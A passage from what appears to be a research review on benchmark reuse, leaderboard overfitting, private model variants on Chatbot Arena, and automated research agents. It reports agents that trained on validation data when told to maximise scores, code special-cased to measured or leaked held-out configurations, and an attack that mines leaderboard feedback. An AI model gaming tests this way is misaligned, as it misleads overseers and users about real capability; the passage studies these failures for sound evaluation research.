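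Kaggle is a harder test because its public leaderboard gives every submission an exact score, but Roelofs and colleagues still found little overfitting. Similarity between the submissions seems to be the better explanation. Blum and Hardt split the private data of the photo-quality contest at random 20 times and found that the top 50 entries' scores mostly rose or fell together, because the entries made mistakes on roughly the same photos. The number of classes is unlikely to be the main reason, since the contests scored by AUC have only two classes and their plots looked much like the others.

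In the muscle ultrasound contest, Kooklan's larger changes held up on the private data more often than the late corrections he made for tiny public gains. This supports the idea behind the Ladder. A Ladder with a sensible step would have hidden most of the misleading gains.

These explanations mostly do not apply to the GSM1k results. All five limit how much information can reach a model through its scores, but a leaked problem reaches it through the training data. The description-length argument fails here because the referee has the training data, which is assumed to contain nothing about the test set. The similarity explanation does apply to checkpoint selection, because successive checkpoints share many mistakes.

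None of the explanations accounts for every case, and nobody has varied one factor in real research while holding the others fixed. Feldman and colleagues varied the number of classes, but only in simulated attacks.

### When reuse is likely to be safe

Hardt's book *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (2026) describes the benchmark as one simple trick, in which model builders may do anything they like with the training set and then compete for rank on the test set. The book argues that this has worked, but that benchmarks now face a crisis. Allouah and Duchi cite it, along with Blum and Hardt, for the view that reacting mainly to clear improvements protects against overfitting, but they show that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports many scores.

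A ranking asks less of a test set than an accurate score does, because luck that all models share cancels out. Even so, the explanations depend on a few common conditions:

- **Limited feedback.** Only a small amount of information about the test set should influence later models. People can achieve this by ignoring small gains, by making limited use of old scores or by keeping only methods with a short description. A script that reacts to every tiny change in the score does the opposite.
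- **A large test set.** Every bound shrinks as the number of items grows, and for most of them, four times as many items halve the possible error. Few classes and a low starting accuracy leave more room for luck, so they call for more items.
- **Similar candidates.** A thousand versions of one network offer fewer independent chances than a thousand unrelated models. The coin-tossing attack uses labelings that have nothing in common.
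- **Real improvements larger than the noise.** On ImageNet, picking the best of 1,000 equally good models would add about half a point, while accuracy rose by 26 points between AlexNet and PNASNet. Once models differ by only a few tenths of a point, the same amount of luck can decide which one comes first.

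## Language-model leaderboards: private trials and many separate scores

Current language-model leaderboards often give developers much more feedback than older benchmarks did. Some let a developer privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best. Many also report a separate score for each task, so a model can lead one ranking without leading overall. Both features weaken the case that reusing a benchmark will remain harmless.

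### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. A model that leads another by 50 rating points is expected to win about 57% of the votes between them.

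Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Most of the team work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They counted the private variants tested between January and March 2025 and found 27 from Meta, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. A developer could see each variant's results without having to publish them.

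Singh and colleagues call this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies, and they found no private variants from academic labs. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants, capacity permitting. It says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

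### Why new votes don't remove the luck

Visitors keep writing new prompts, so Arena has no fixed set of test items to overfit. But each rating still has some chance error because the number of votes is limited, so the top-rated of several equally good variants probably had lucky votes. If the published rating includes the votes used to choose the variant, it is too high, even if no prompt appeared twice.

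For two evenly matched models, 3,000 votes give a win rate with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/3{,}000} \approx 0.9$ percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points (ignoring uncertainty in the opponents' ratings). The table uses this error to estimate how much the best of several equally good variants would be overrated on average.

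| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The operators' own simulation gave a similar result, about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. They note that the inflation fades as new votes come in. If a variant was overrated by 13 points after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would roughly halve the error, and another 27,000 would reduce it to about one point. Counting only votes cast after the variant was chosen would remove the inflation at once, because those votes act as a held-out set.

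Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The site's operators object that the confidence intervals, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, and two identical models with such intervals would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who published only the higher rating would still overtake any competitor ranked between the two copies by luck.

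### Real differences between variants

Private variants usually differ, so picking the one with the highest score can also find a better model. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly ahead on different internal benchmarks. The versions received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. The difference is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably isn't all luck.

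In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points, though a summary box in the paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants. An earlier version of the simulation drew ratings from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators argued that this spread determined the whole result. They also objected that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. The later version generates individual contests and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, but it still relies on an assumption about how much the variants differ in strength.

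A rough calculation separates the two parts. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, luck would account for a standard deviation of 6.3, which is only about 6% of the variance. On average, the same share of the winner's gain would be luck:

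$$50 \times \frac{6.3^2}{27^2} \approx 3 \text{ points}$$

The other 47 points would be a real advantage with Arena's voters. The operators see no problem with this part, since one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. However, it makes comparisons unfair if developers test different numbers of variants. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues show that a developer whose models are weaker on average can overtake a stronger rival that submits only one model. The same happened in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments when they tuned only one model on the test set.

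An advantage with Arena's voters may also not carry over to other uses, or even to the downloadable version of the model. After Meta released Llama 4, Arena's operators said the company should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. They also said they would add the publicly released version and change their rules (statement quoted in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the result of every private test and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither measure, so developers may still test multiple variants and receive the results privately. If a model was tested before its release, Arena marks its rating as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This addresses lucky scores from private testing, but some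 developers can still test more variants than others.

### What developers gain from Arena's prompts

Arena also shares conversations with the developers of the unreleased models it tests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data on the site, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

Old prompts are useful because visitors often ask the same things. In a sample of prompts sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January 2025. Counting near copies raises the figure to 9%.

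To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a Cohere model the same amount of training on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. On ArenaHard, another language model judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
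|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. Arena's operators reply that ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's Arena rating would rise as much.

The gain could also be real, since practice on Arena prompts, like other training on the test task, may help a model with new Arena prompts. MMLU measures something else, so a flat score there shows only that the benefit is narrow. A developer with more Arena data could therefore climb the leaderboard without having a better model for other purposes.

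### Hidden variants and lucky winners on fixed benchmarks

Developers can also test private variants on benchmarks with fixed items, often without anyone else knowing. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tested with a published lead still being statistically significant. If a developer tested only one model, a lead of 1.64 standard errors over a given rival is significant at the 5% level. With 27 independent variants, the required lead rises to about 2.9 standard errors.

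Yang and Chen find that 27 variants of one model require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent models, because variants share many mistakes. The equivalent number depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated, and this correlation must be calculated from the scores used for ranking. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 across individual items but only 0.46 for the overall score, because that score gave equal weight to a large benchmark and a much smaller, noisier one.

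Yang and Chen applied this test to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for models with public weights. They compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers. In 391 pairs, the lead was not significant even assuming that nobody had tested hidden variants. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors, which would be significant if its developer had tested only that model. If scores were moderately correlated, the lead would still be significant with 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not with 27.

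The highest score on a public leaderboard is also likely to be inflated by luck, even if every developer submits just one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measure this effect, known as the winner's curse, on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly draw a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models on it, and compare the winner's score on the sample with its score on the full benchmark. They scale this difference down, because the sample has fewer tasks, to estimate how much luck contributed to the top score on the full benchmark.

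These estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leading entries were tied at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

To check their method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. The errors were large partly because the ranking used only half of the tasks.

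Both papers treat the competing models as fixed in advance. Yang and Chen explicitly exclude the case where a developer uses scores to design the next variant. In that case, adaptive overfitting becomes possible and the number of separate scores matters.

### How several criteria produce many winners

Blum and Hardt's Ladder protects a leaderboard by releasing a new score only when a model clearly beats the best so far. Allouah and Duchi consider users who want different things from a model and so disagree about which is best. In their setting, a benchmark scores each model on several criteria, such as different tasks, cost or safety. Users choose how much weight to give each criterion, and the leaderboard reports the best weighted score so far.

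Their example has two criteria and three models, submitted in the order shown. The numbers are error rates, so lower is better.

| Model | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Equal weights | Criterion 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.40 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | **0.10** |

With equal weights, B beats A by 0.10 and sets a record. C is worse than B, so a leaderboard with only this ranking would reveal only that C's score didn't set a record. But for a user who cares only about criterion 2, C beats B by 0.30. To serve this user too, the leaderboard must release another score, which contains information about the test items.

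The Ladder's minimum step limits the number of such records in a single ranking. When there are several criteria, Allouah and Duchi use the term "frontier capacity" for the number of models that can each become best by a fixed margin under some weighting of them. This capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

An attacker can use these records to recover the information the Ladder was meant to hide. Suppose the attacker knows that model C has an error rate of 10% on criterion 2, and replaces C's answers on some items with random guesses. If the leaderboard now reports 9.8%, the attacker learns that the guesses did slightly better than expected on this test set. The change is small enough that C still wins under the chosen weights, so the leaderboard has to report the new score. The attacker can repeat this with other models that win under other weights, then combine the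 lucky guesses as in the majority-vote attack.

Allouah and Duchi prove how large the test set must be to keep all the reported best scores accurate. For $k$ submissions, $d$ criteria and a fixed accuracy, the number of test items needed is of order

$$\begin{cases} \log k & \text{if } d \text{ is fixed,}\\ \sqrt{k} & \text{if } d \ge C\log k, \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a constant. These figures assume the best possible method of releasing scores, including adding noise. If the number of submissions rises from 1,000 to a million, $\log k$ doubles but $\sqrt{k}$ grows about 32-fold. The large requirement thus sets in with surprisingly few criteria, because their number only has to keep pace with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

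Naming only the winner, without publishing scores, doesn't avoid the $\sqrt{k}$ requirement. The attacker can submit two nearly identical models, one containing the random guesses and the other with a known error rate, and see which wins. Repeating the comparison with different known rates narrows down the first model's error rate.

Restricting users to rankings on one criterion at a time, with no way to combine criteria, does help. The number of criteria then has to grow in proportion to $k$ before the requirement reaches $\sqrt{k}$. But the theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so it doesn't give a practical limit for a benchmark with five or ten criteria.

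### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi therefore tried an attack on archived results from four benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. The attack uses routers, which are programs that choose which of two existing models answers each prompt.

1. They divided each benchmark's items into a small calibration set, a reused test set and a held-out set.
2. On the calibration set, they chose two strong models that often succeed on different items. For HELM Capabilities, these were xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3.
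3. They created thousands of routers that choose between the two models at random for each prompt. They could calculate a router's score from the archived results without running either model.
4. They submitted the routers to a simulated leaderboard. With single-score feedback, it published a router's overall score only if that score set a record. With multi-criterion feedback, it published a router's scores on all criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on one.
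5. The attacker kept the routers that had set records or, with multi-criterion feedback, the published ones that beat the average of the two original models. The final router sent each prompt to the model that most of these routers had chosen.

The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. Only the final router depended on earlier feedback. Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials per benchmark, each with a new random split of the items into reused and held-out sets.

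For each trial, the score gap is the largest difference at any point between the best published overall score on the reused set and the best overall score on the held-out set. The next table gives the 90th percentile of this gap across trials. A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the original models on the reused set but not on the held-out set.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Score gap, multi-criterion (points) | Score gap, single score (points) | False winners, multi-criterion | False winners, single score |
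|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial, so every apparent win was false. HELM Lite shows most clearly why the kind of feedback matters. The leaderboard published the scores of about 13,000 random routers per trial with multi-criterion feedback, but a total of only about two across all 250 trials with single-score feedback, so in the single-score trials the attacker almost never had anything to combine.

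The score gaps overstate the effect of the attack because they include ordinary chance differences between the reused and held-out items. On HELM Lite, the single-score gap was 2 points even though the attacker received almost no feedback. The difference between the two kinds of feedback, 4.2 points on average, is better evidence of the harm from publishing more scores. The false-winner rates also depend on how many original models a router had to beat, which was 68 on HELM Capabilities but only seven on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

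A stricter rule for publishing scores lowers the false-winner rate. On HELM Capabilities, Allouah and Duchi required each new submission to improve on all earlier ones by more than half a point under some weighting. The rate fell to 66.8% with multi-criterion feedback, and to 8.4% when the same margin applied to a single score. Larger margins reduced it further but can also hide real improvements.

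Ordinary developers don't submit thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work runs into this problem. Real variants are more alike, and developers may respond to only a few of the published scores. But many leaderboards publish every task score for every submission, which is more than the simulated leaderboards released. Measuring the risk in practice would mean tracing which scores guided later models and testing whether the gains hold up on fresh data.

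## Automated research agents: validation scores against held-out scores

It is much easier to reconstruct which scores influenced an AI agent than which influenced a human researcher, because experimenters control every score the agent receives and can start a fresh copy with no memory of earlier runs. Agents are also a harder test of the reassuring results about overfitting by human researchers, because one run can train and score hundreds of models and an agent may act on gains that a person would ignore.

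In most of the following experiments, the agent guides its search by scores on a validation set, and the experimenters then score its models on a held-out set. The validation set therefore serves as the reused test set. If both sets are random samples from the same source, any difference between the two scores comes from overfitting or chance, as on Kaggle.

### An agent that searches and another that rebuilds the result

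Bertran and colleagues ran such an experiment on eight tasks, using Anthropic's Claude Opus for every agent. In five tasks, the agent built a classifier for census data (predicting income), film reviews from SST-2 (predicting sentiment), synthetic gene-expression data, or images from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In the other three, it built a language model, an image generator or a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer.

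1. An explorer agent edits a training script, trains a model and submits it. It receives only the validation score, then decides what to try next, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. Whenever a model sets a new record, the experimenters save it as a checkpoint.
3. A second agent reads the explorer's records and describes the checkpoint's method in at most 64 tokens, or at most 32.
4. A fresh agent receives this prompt and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. It writes its own script and trains a model without tuning it.

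The experiment tests Arora and Zhang's argument that a method with a short description can't contain much information about the test set. An advantage that depended on particular validation items would be hard to pass on in 32 tokens.

Validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout the search on all eight tasks. With either a 32-token or a 64-token prompt, the rebuilt models matched the explorer's at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. For the language model, the explorer made about 30 non-default choices, yet a 16-token prompt was enough to reproduce its held-out performance. Performance fell sharply with an 8-token prompt.

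The count of 38 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rebuilt model counted as a match if its score was at most 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms. At 94% accuracy, that allows a loss of 4.7 points, more than reuse seems to have added to most scores on older benchmarks. Some tasks also needed hardly any description. When Bertran and colleagues left the prompt empty, the rebuilt models reached 91.1% on SST-2 and 79.2% on the income task, both within 5% of the best models in a later experiment (94.3% and 81.9%). On the gene data, an empty prompt gave 61.8%, compared with 74.9% for the best model. The close agreement between validation and held-out scores is more direct evidence against overfitting.

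### A Ladder that answers only yes or no

Bertran and colleagues then restricted the explorer further with a one-bit version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, in which the explorer learns only whether its model beat the best so far. Over three runs per task, these explorers' held-out scores matched or slightly exceeded those of explorers that saw full scores on all eight tasks. The agents apparently gained little from knowing the exact scores.

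One-bit feedback also allows a guarantee. Suppose the experimenters fix in advance a maximum of $T$ submissions and $K$ improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. By the time of the $j$-th improvement, the other $j-1$ must have fallen somewhere among the remaining $T-1$ submissions, so the number of possible feedback sequences is at most

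$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

With the training data and the agent's random choices held fixed, each sequence leads to exactly one model. In principle, someone could list all these models without looking at the validation set, so they count as fixed in advance. The bound that Blum and Hardt give for $k$ fixed models therefore applies, with $k = N_j$. To be right about all $K$ improvements with probability $1-\delta$, each gets a failure probability of $\delta/K$. With $n$ validation items, the margin of error is then

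$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_jK/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 5,000 items, 50 submissions, seven improvements and 95% confidence, $N_7 = \binom{49}{6} = 13{,}983{,}816$, and

$$\varepsilon_7 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 13{,}983{,}816 \times 140)}{10{,}000}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{22.1}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.047$$

The seventh record is therefore within 4.7 points of the model's true accuracy, and the first is within 2.4. With 1,000 submissions instead of 50, the margin for the seventh would grow only to 6.4 points.

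Without the limit on improvements, 1,000 yes-or-no answers could form $2^{1000}$ possible sequences, and the margin would be about 26 points. Gallego (2026) proves in *Gaming Without an Attacker* that one-bit comparisons can inflate a score by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ after $k$ rounds if the submitted programs can recognise individual test items.

Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter margin for classification, using the fact that accuracies far from 50% vary less by chance. The table lists this margin for the last record on each task.

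| Task | Validation items | Final accuracy | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 |
| Income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 |
| SST-2 | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 |

The differences between validation and held-out accuracy on these five tasks ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points. For the final models, such a difference has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap near the top of the range. The results are consistent with mild inflation, of about the size found on older benchmarks.

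### Agents that could read the validation examples

Bertran and colleagues deliberately provoked overfitting to check that rebuilding a model can expose it. They gave explorers the validation examples with their labels and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. On five tasks they also made the validation set smaller. CIFAR-10, for instance, had 200 validation images instead of 5,000, and 10% of its labels were wrong.

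At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was now more than 10% better than the held-out score. The explorers had trained on the validation examples, by mixing them into the training data or fine-tuning on them afterwards. Fresh agents given a 128-token description could not reproduce these gains. Their models fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

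This shows that rebuilding can detect contamination from large-scale training on validation data. Adaptive overfitting by an agent that sees only scores is usually much smaller, so the result doesn't establish that rebuilding would detect it. The experiment also changed the instructions and the access to the examples together, so we can't infer from it how the aggressive prompt would affect an agent without that access.

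### Memorised data and the limits of the guarantee

The one-bit guarantee assumes the agent learns about the validation set only through the feedback. But Claude may have seen CIFAR-10 or SST-2 during its own training. Bertran and colleagues argue that this had no large effect, because the explorers needed many rounds to reach their best models and very short prompts failed. For ImageNet, they banned pretrained models, which might have seen the validation images.

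The held-out scores can't settle this question for the public benchmarks. For most tasks, Bertran and colleagues made the validation and held-out sets by splitting the standard evaluation data in half. If Claude had memorised that data, or had learned from years of published results which methods do well on it, both scores would be inflated and the gap between them could stay small. The gene-expression task is a better check because its data are synthetic, and its gap was also small. Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with data collected after the model's training ended.

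The guarantee covers the explorer's models only under one-bit feedback, with limits chosen before the run. For the longer searches with full scores, the theory bounds only the error of the rebuilt model. That bound is loose, at about 20 points for a 32-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 items. The one-bit bound also assumes a single measure of success, while the leaderboards that Allouah and Duchi studied have several criteria.

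### Search on MLE-bench

Results on MLE-bench, the collection of Kaggle tasks for AI agents, look much less reassuring at first. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studied agents that spend 24 hours drafting, debugging and improving solutions to 22 of these tasks. An agent estimates each solution's quality by cross-validation on the training data and submits the one with the best estimate. For AIDE, an earlier agent, the medal rate implied by the validation scores kept rising throughout the 24 hours, while the true medal rate levelled off and fell slightly.

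Toledo and colleagues then picked the final solution by its test score instead, without changing the search. This raised the share of attempts that would have won a Kaggle medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Two of the four agents now matched an agent that used test scores throughout, because they had already found good solutions but submitted others.

The 9 to 13 points do not measure score inflation, although Toledo and colleagues call the result systematic overfitting. The highest of many test scores is partly luck, so choosing by test score would appear to help even if all the solutions were equally good. A tiny change in score can also decide whether a solution earns a medal.

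Much of the same team later found a different cause. In *AIRA2* (2026), Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues point out that the earlier agents calculated their own validation scores and could split the data differently each time. A solution could score best because of an easy split or a bug in its scoring code, and one bug produced perfect scores on any split. The new system scores every solution the same way on a fixed tenth of the labelled data, whose labels the agents can't see. It chooses the final solution using another tenth that wasn't used in the search.

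The table gives the average percentage of human Kaggle entries that the agents beat on 30 tasks. The standard errors are about four points.

| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents calculate their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With fixed scoring, longer searches kept helping. Choosing the final solution by its score on the tenth of the data used in the search worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on the untouched tenth. If the search had badly overfitted the first tenth, the untouched tenth should have led to clearly better choices. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline, though they expect that true overfitting could still appear with more computing power.

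Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, offer further evidence that consistent scoring matters. When their agents made repeated independent attempts, they lost 6.8 percentile points by choosing their own submission instead of the one with the best test score, compared with 1.9 points in one continuous session. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that an agent in a single session reuses the same validation code, which makes its scores easier to compare. On a smaller set of tasks, the loss was 2.8 points for one session, 4.0 for three parallel sessions, and 9.7 when the three could send one another messages.

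### When more tuning makes a model worse

An inflated validation score does no harm to the final model if the search still picks the right candidate. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore measure something else. They ask whether a tuning program replaces a good configuration with one that has a better validation score but does worse on new data. Write $\lambda_t^*$ for the configuration with the best validation score after $t$ trials. Overtuning is

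$$\text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$$

where "test" is the error on new data. Suppose a model starts with a test error of 20%, and successive validation winners have test errors of 17%, 15% and 16%. Overtuning is one point. Since the best winner had improved on the start by five points, the search lost a fifth of its gain, a relative overtuning of 0.2. Above 1, the final model is worse than the first one tried, which Schneider and colleagues call severe.

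A reanalysis of seven large collections of tuning runs excluded runs where tuning hardly improved test performance. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and about 10% had severe overtuning. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

One of these two collections, with 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each on datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples, allowed a closer look at the causes of overtuning. Overtuning was rarer and milder with more data and with repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many splits. It was worse for flexible models, such as boosted trees and neural networks, than for a simple linear model. Longer searches made it more likely, but this effect levelled off.

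Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with Bayesian optimisation, one of the score-guided methods that Fregonara and colleagues expected to produce larger gaps. The two Bayesian programs raised the odds of some overtuning by about 9% and 21%. But when overtuning occurred, it was about a quarter smaller than with random search, and one of the programs found significantly better models. Using earlier scores to guide the search is therefore not always worse than searching at random, at least over 250 trials.

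### Correcting the winner's score in prompt tuning

Developers also use automated search to improve the prompt for a language model without changing the model. Reporting the best prompt's score invites the same winner's curse as on leaderboards. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured it for 11 models on mathematics and law questions, using two tuning programs. They propose a correction called SIREN:

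1. The developer ends the search, fixes a shortlist of prompts and takes a pool of questions that the search did not use.
2. SIREN splits the pool in half at random and scores every prompt on the first half. Prompts with higher scores get more weight.
3. It then calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
4. It repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results. A bootstrap, which randomly reweights the questions, gives a confidence interval.

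The winner's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the study's reference value, depending on the subject and tuning program. SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of that value on average.

However, the reference value uses SIREN's nearly flat weighting, in which a prompt that is ten points more accurate than another gets only about 10% more weight. Much of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is therefore the real difference between the best prompt and an average one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the figure mixes estimation error with differences between reporting rules.

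Another method in the study better estimates how much luck raised the winner's score. It picks the single best prompt on one half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages over several splits. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score in all four combinations of subject and tuning program. This gap may slightly overstate the luck, because the best prompt is harder to find with half as many questions.

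SIREN's statistical guarantee holds for a fixed shortlist and new questions. It doesn't cover how well the whole search would do if someone ran it again.

### Why some searches overfit badly

The mild results come mostly from searches that received only scores, calculated the same way each time on thousands of items. On MLE-bench, inconsistent scoring was enough to stop progress. Having few independent cases can be even worse. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had data from six models and received only the prediction error, measured on each model in turn after fitting the method to the other five.

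Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, went from 3.90 to 4.00. Each score drew on many task results, but the validation set effectively had only six items, one per model. The search in Bertran and colleagues' experiment ran for up to several hundred rounds with far less overfitting, so the number of trials can't be the main reason for the difference in overfitting.

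Searches can also overfit badly when a program can detect the cases on which it will be measured. Gallego had three language models speed up programs for graphics chips, using feedback from a few measured configurations, such as particular input sizes. Of the 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on these configurations, 16 did not gain that much on a configuration kept out of the search. Two of the 16 had no room to improve there, and nine others had gained their speed in ways that suited only the measured cases.

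One program, written by Claude Opus 4.7, had a fast path for the setting that all the measured cases shared. It ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on those cases, but 10% slower on the held-out one. The instructions had asked for code that worked with any setting, and nobody had told the models to exploit the measurements. The held-out configurations were deliberately chosen to differ from the measured ones, so these failures partly reflect a difference in distribution. A new random sample of configurations like the measured ones would not have revealed them.

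The held-out case also has to stay secret. The instructions for three of Gallego's tasks accidentally revealed it, and four programs contained code written specially for it and passed the held-out check. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran the searches, the special code disappeared in all four cases.

Prompt-tuning programs can also improve performance on familiar tasks without improving it on others. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that one such program, GEPA, produced strong gains on a first group of computer tasks, but that its changes helped performance little or even hurt it once new tasks arrived.

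With a fixed search budget, a larger validation set makes a candidate less likely to win by luck, but fewer candidates can be tried. In *RoboPhD* (2026), GEPA could try only about seven candidates when it scored each on 200 examples. With 100 examples it could try about 13, and test scores improved in all eight comparisons. With so few candidates, trying more of them helped more than scoring each one more reliably. This result is weak evidence about searches with hundreds of candidates, where the winner is more likely to have been lucky.

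## Alignment metrics under automated search

The agents in those experiments were improving accuracy, speed or prediction error, which a program can check against known answers. Agents can also search for training methods that make a language model safer. The score is then an alignment metric, such as the share of test prompts on which the model lies, agrees with a user's false belief (sycophancy) or helps with a harmful request. Often no answer key exists, so another language model judges each response.

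*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures lying by giving a model a task that puts it under pressure to state something false, then asking about the same fact neutrally several times to find out what the model "believes". A judge model reduces each reply to a plain claim, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A program counts a lie if the claim made under pressure contradicts the neutral one. By this measure, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The automatic result matched hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples.

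Evasive replies don't count as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score, which is a problem of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that those for alignment often target concepts with contested definitions, such as harmlessness. Only 16% of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

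An alignment score can be too high because the test prompts happened to suit the model, or because the judge rewards the wrong behaviour. Testing on fresh prompts corrects only the first problem.

### Agents that trained models to behave better

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten alignment failures. These included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model processes).

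1. Five agents work on one failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They share a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard.
2. An agent proposes a training method. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model.
3. The method trains a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, for about half an hour on one GPU.
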